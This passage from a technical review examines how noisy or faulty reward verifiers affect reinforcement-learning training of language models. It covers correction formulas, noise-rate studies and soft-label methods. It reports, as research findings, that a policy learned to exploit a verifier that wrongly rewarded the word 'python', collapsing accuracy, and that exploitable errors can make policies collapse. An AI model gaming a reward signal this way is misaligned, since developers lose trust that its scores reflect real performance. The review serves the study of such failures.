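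| False positives, false negatives | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | – | 65.7 | – |
| 5%, 15% | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| 10%, 20% | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 20%, 30% | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 30%, 40% | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 40%, 50% | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

These runs used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With false-positive rate $\rho^+$ and false-negative rate $\rho^-$, the corrected training signal for response $i$ is

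$$\hat A_i = \frac{\tilde r_i - \text{mean}(\tilde r)}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

where $\tilde r_i$ is the noisy reward. When the same rates apply to every response, the correction only multiplies the signal by a constant, which is 1.43 for rates of 10% and 20%. It doesn't identify any wrong rewards. A developer could get the same balance between reward and drift by weakening the penalty, which is why the four-way comparison has to control for scale.

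The corrected Llama model beat the clean baseline by 5 points, which is odd because, on average, correction only restores the signal that clean rewards would give. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. Random variation or poor settings for the clean run could also explain the gain, and the accuracy tables don't show the spread across seeds. When real reward models replaced the artificial noise, correction raised accuracy on these problems by up to 6.7 points.

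*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) also reports that, with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, corrected training stayed close to clean training on average across six mathematics benchmarks.

Large datasets can compensate for a lot of random noise. Aouad and colleagues found a $\sqrt{\log M}$ trend in the number of comparisons $M$, and it persisted with 33.6% of the 300,000 labels reversed. The noise could still have lowered the reward without changing the shape of the curve, because they fitted its height and slope separately for each setting.

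A rough calculation shows why the loss might be modest. With a flip rate of $e$, a label on a close pair is worth about $(1-2e)^2$ clean labels. At a flip rate of 33.6%, 300,000 noisy labels are worth about 32,000 clean ones. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, it would fall by only about 9%. By the same formula, a smoothing method as good as doubling the dataset would increase the gain by less than 3% at this size. An effect that small would be very hard to detect in a test of trained policies.

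### Why studies of noisy verifiers disagree

A verifier is a program or model that checks whether an answer is correct. Recent studies of training with faulty verifiers seem to contradict each other, as two of the titles suggest.

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 programming problems, using unit tests as the verifier. In their main experiment, they inverted the test results for all of a prompt's responses at once, with a fixed probability. The average score was within 1 percentage point of the clean baseline at noise rates up to 20%, 2 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. The 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a loss larger than one point is quite possible.

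Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a mathematics model with wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. Earlier work had reported much smaller losses with supposedly all-wrong answers, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those answers were correct. They also corrected 372 of 600 examples in a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Training on the original versions gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones.

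The noise rates in the two studies aren't comparable. Inverting half of all test results leaves no useful signal on average, but if half the reference answers are wrong, the model can still learn from the correct half. At 10% noise, the measured losses were small in both studies.

The studies also differ in whether errors are redrawn or fixed. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a prompt came up. If training uses each prompt nine times and each reward has a 20% chance of being inverted, correct rewards outnumber inverted ones for 98% of prompts. If the errors are instead drawn once and kept, 20% of prompts give the wrong reward every time. Human ratings have fixed errors because the developer collects them once and reuses them. These errors average out only across similar answers, so plentiful data matters. The errors in the study by Aouad and colleagues were also fixed, but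 training used each label only once and had 300 pairs per prompt.

Random errors are also less harmful than systematic ones that a policy can exploit. Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that the model already tended to give, so training rewarded its existing mistakes. Correcting for the average error rate didn't help, even with the true rate. In a more extreme experiment by Gupta and Joshi on arithmetic tasks, the verifier wrongly rewarded responses containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. When a different systematic error occurred only half the time, the policy didn't learn to exploit it.

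Gupta and Joshi conclude from the 58 studies that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors the policy can exploit may stop learning or make the policy collapse. Random noise can still lower final accuracy when training is short or strongly penalises drift. The effect also varies by model. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% without noise, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical.

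This matters for smoothing because a curve's misfit is the kind of error a policy can exploit. The break-even rule weights noise and misfit equally, so it can favour labels that train a worse policy. A developer whose labels are near the break-even point should therefore prefer the raw labels.

### Direct evidence for trend-fitted labels

No known published experiment compares language models trained on raw ratings with models trained on trend-fitted ratings, though one may exist. For now, the case for training on fitted values rests on statistical theory and studies of human judges. Subtracting a length trend and converting scores to ranks have both improved policies in some tests, but neither method trains on fitted values.

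The closest evidence comes from soft labels. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, estimate how likely each recorded preference is to be correct. If $p$ is the policy's own probability that the recorded winner is better and $\eta$ is the annotator's estimated reliability, the new label is

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

If an annotator has a reliability of 0.8 and the policy gives a win they recorded a probability of 0.3, the method assigns that win a soft label of 0.63. If the policy gives it a probability of only 0.1, the label falls to 0.31 and training favours the other response. The method then updates the policy and the reliabilities and repeats the calculation.

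Cao and colleagues added this step to four training methods, including DPO, with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They report gains of up to 7.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 over the same methods without it. This supports the idea that smoothed preferences can train better policies. However, the estimate is based on the full text of both responses, so it can use information that a curve fitted to level of detail leaves out. It can also reinforce a shared mistake, because the proof that it recovers the annotators' true reliability assumes that the policy's probabilities are already correct.

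Before paying for human comparisons, a developer can run a cheap trial that treats a large reward model's scores as the truth, as Gao and colleagues did. The developer adds random noise of the measured size to those scores and fits the trend, then trains one small policy on the noisy scores and another on the fitted trend, and uses the large model to compare their answers. Even 20,000 comparisons cost little this way, so the main expense is training enough pairs of policies. The result is useful only if the large model's scores vary with level of detail about as smoothly as people's ratings do. The developer can check this by fitting the same curve to both and comparing the misfit that remains after subtracting the noise.
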